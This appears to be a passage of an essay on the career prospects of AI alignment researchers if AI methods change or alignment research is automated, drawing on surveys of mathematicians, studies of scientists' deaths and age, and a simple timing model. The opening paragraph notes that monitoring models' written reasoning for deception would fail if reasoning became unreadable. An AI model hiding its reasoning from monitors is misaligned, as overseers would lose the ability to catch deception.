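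How much a researcher would lose depends on what their technique assumes. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some alignment researchers monitor that text for signs of deception. If a new system reasoned in numbers that nobody can read, they would have nothing to monitor. Some methods for working out what the parts of a network represent should work on any deep network trained by gradient descent, but perhaps not on a system that learns differently. Restricting what an AI system can do and checking its work before anyone relies on it assume much less about how the system works. But even a technique that researchers could apply unchanged might fail if training shaped the new system's behaviour differently.

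Deep learning also brought money and jobs, so a specialist in an obsolete method could retrain in an expanding field. A better speech recogniser earns money, so companies had a reason to hire people who could build one. The commercial case for alignment is less direct, and much of the work depends on AI companies and a few philanthropic funders. They might spend more if a new kind of AI seemed dangerous, or less if they decided that the existing research no longer applied to it. I don't think the earlier cases help much in predicting which is more likely.

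People still did the research after each of the earlier changes, so a vision specialist who learned to train neural networks was useful again. AI systems already do some safety research. If they come to do it better than people, understanding the new method may not be enough to get a researcher a job.

### Mathematicians facing automation

Mathematicians have met this problem sooner than alignment researchers. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

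The three organisers, all at MIT, distributed the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and word of mouth, and they warn against treating it as rigorous data. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, and people who expect to leave a field do not always do so. The written answers are still useful because they explain respondents' concerns. One respondent feared that administrators would rather pay for AI than for a postdoctoral grant costing 20 times as much. Another did not enjoy mathematics done mostly by AI and so might leave, as some linguists reportedly left NLP when machine learning took over.

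One respondent was thinking of moving into AI safety. If many mathematicians did the same, established alignment researchers would face new competitors while their own methods were changing, as vision specialists did after 2012.

Computers can check mathematical proofs, so mathematics is probably easier to automate than alignment, where researchers disagree about what counts as a good result. The survey is therefore better evidence of how young researchers react to automation than of when alignment researchers will face it.

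### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied a different kind of shock to a field, the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. They compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived.

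After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the growth came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They drew on newer research and cited less of the subfield's own literature. The additional papers were also unusually influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

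The dead scientists had rarely been able to keep outsiders out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the main government funding panels, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had instead been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, and the growth was indeed concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished one.

If a change of method weakened the standing of alignment's leading figures, outsiders might likewise produce much of the best new work, and the leaders' close collaborators might lose most. But these findings come from deaths, which don't replace a field's methods. The 20.7% figure also covers only papers in the affected subfield, so some collaborators may have moved to other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently, and a good deal of alignment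 research happens inside a few companies.

### Age and new ideas

Azoulay and colleagues note that studies of major scientific changes have found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept them. Their paper's title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. If Planck was right, senior alignment researchers would be slow to accept a new method.

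Plate tectonics, for example, went from the fringe to general acceptance in about ten years, according to Works in Progress, too quickly for a new generation to have replaced the old one. In a 1988 study, Peter Messeri found that older geologists had accepted it sooner than younger ones. Where geologists worked seems to have mattered too. Most in North America had dismissed the earlier theory of continental drift by 1926, while some in Europe and its colonies continued to take it seriously. The historian Henry Frankel attributes the split to differences in local geology. Alignment researchers who work where companies are trying out new kinds of AI might similarly be convinced before their colleagues elsewhere.

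Other changes followed a different pattern. In Frank Sulloway's analysis of 28 scientific controversies, scientists younger than the average were 1.6 times as likely as older ones to support an innovation, although the effect varied greatly between controversies. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study of 12.5 million scientists. As their careers went on, they combined existing ideas in more unusual ways but less often produced work that displaced earlier research. The works they cited also became older, by about one month for each year of a career. At that rate, someone 24 years into a career would cite work two years older, on average, than at the start, a change too small to suggest a refusal to learn.

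These studies mostly measure what scientists believed, cited or published, but accepting a new idea is easier than replacing one's skills. A geologist who accepted that continents move could keep using the same maps and instruments. An alignment researcher might accept that AI had changed and still lack the skills to contribute much.

### A new method or automated research first?

Many people in the field expect AI to reach human level without a great change of method. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews in which many respondents thought the first human-level AI would resemble a larger GPT-4 with some improvements and added software to let it act as an agent. A smaller group thought it would require bigger breakthroughs. Many NLP researchers misjudged such questions shortly before ChatGPT.

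*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a new method would make little difference to forecasts of AI progress, because leading companies have no reason to risk one while larger language models keep improving. If the models stopped improving, the companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would resume where it had left off. This may be right about AI's abilities, but steady progress in a technology does not protect the people who specialise in it. Translation kept improving when neural networks replaced phrase tables, but skill at tuning phrase tables lost most of its value.

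For an alignment researcher, it matters whether a change of method or the full automation of alignment research comes first, and by how long. Suppose each has a constant chance of arriving in any year, independently of the other. If the average wait is *M* years for the change of method and *A* years for automation, the chance that the change comes first is *A* / (*A* + *M*). The chance that automation then takes at least three more years is e^(−3/*A*). Three years is a reasonable period to consider because machine learning scientists who persisted with their earlier work after 2012 had no measurable citation penalty for about that long.

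The table uses an invented average wait of ten years for a change of method.

| Average wait for automation | Change of method comes first | Change comes at least three years before automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17% | 4% |
| 5 years | 33% | 18% |
| 20 years | 67% | 57% |

Someone who expects research to be automated soon therefore has little reason to prepare for another change of method, while the history of deep learning is much more relevant to someone who expects automation to take decades. But this assumes that the two changes are independent, which is doubtful. AI systems that can do research might discover a new way to build AI, so both changes could arrive almost together.

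### Training people when time may be short

If automation is close, training new alignment researchers may also be a poor investment, because AI could overtake them before they have done much useful work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for continuing even research that people will not have time to finish. Future AI systems could still use an incomplete research programme to decide what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which problems matter.

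The argument is more convincing for ideas than for careers, because others can take over a written research programme but its originator may still not have a job. An unfinished idea may also not help much if companies have only months to decide how to make their systems safe. They would be more likely to adopt an approach that people had already tested and argued for, so researchers have a reason to bring some projects close to completion.

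Alignment organisations still recruit. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommends that readers consider jobs teaching courses, matching newcomers with mentors or managing researchers. Its examples include fellowships from MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. The risk of such training depends largely on its length. A fellowship of a few months can be worthwhile even if automation is only two or three years away, whereas a student who begins a five-year doctorate is relying on the slower forecasts.
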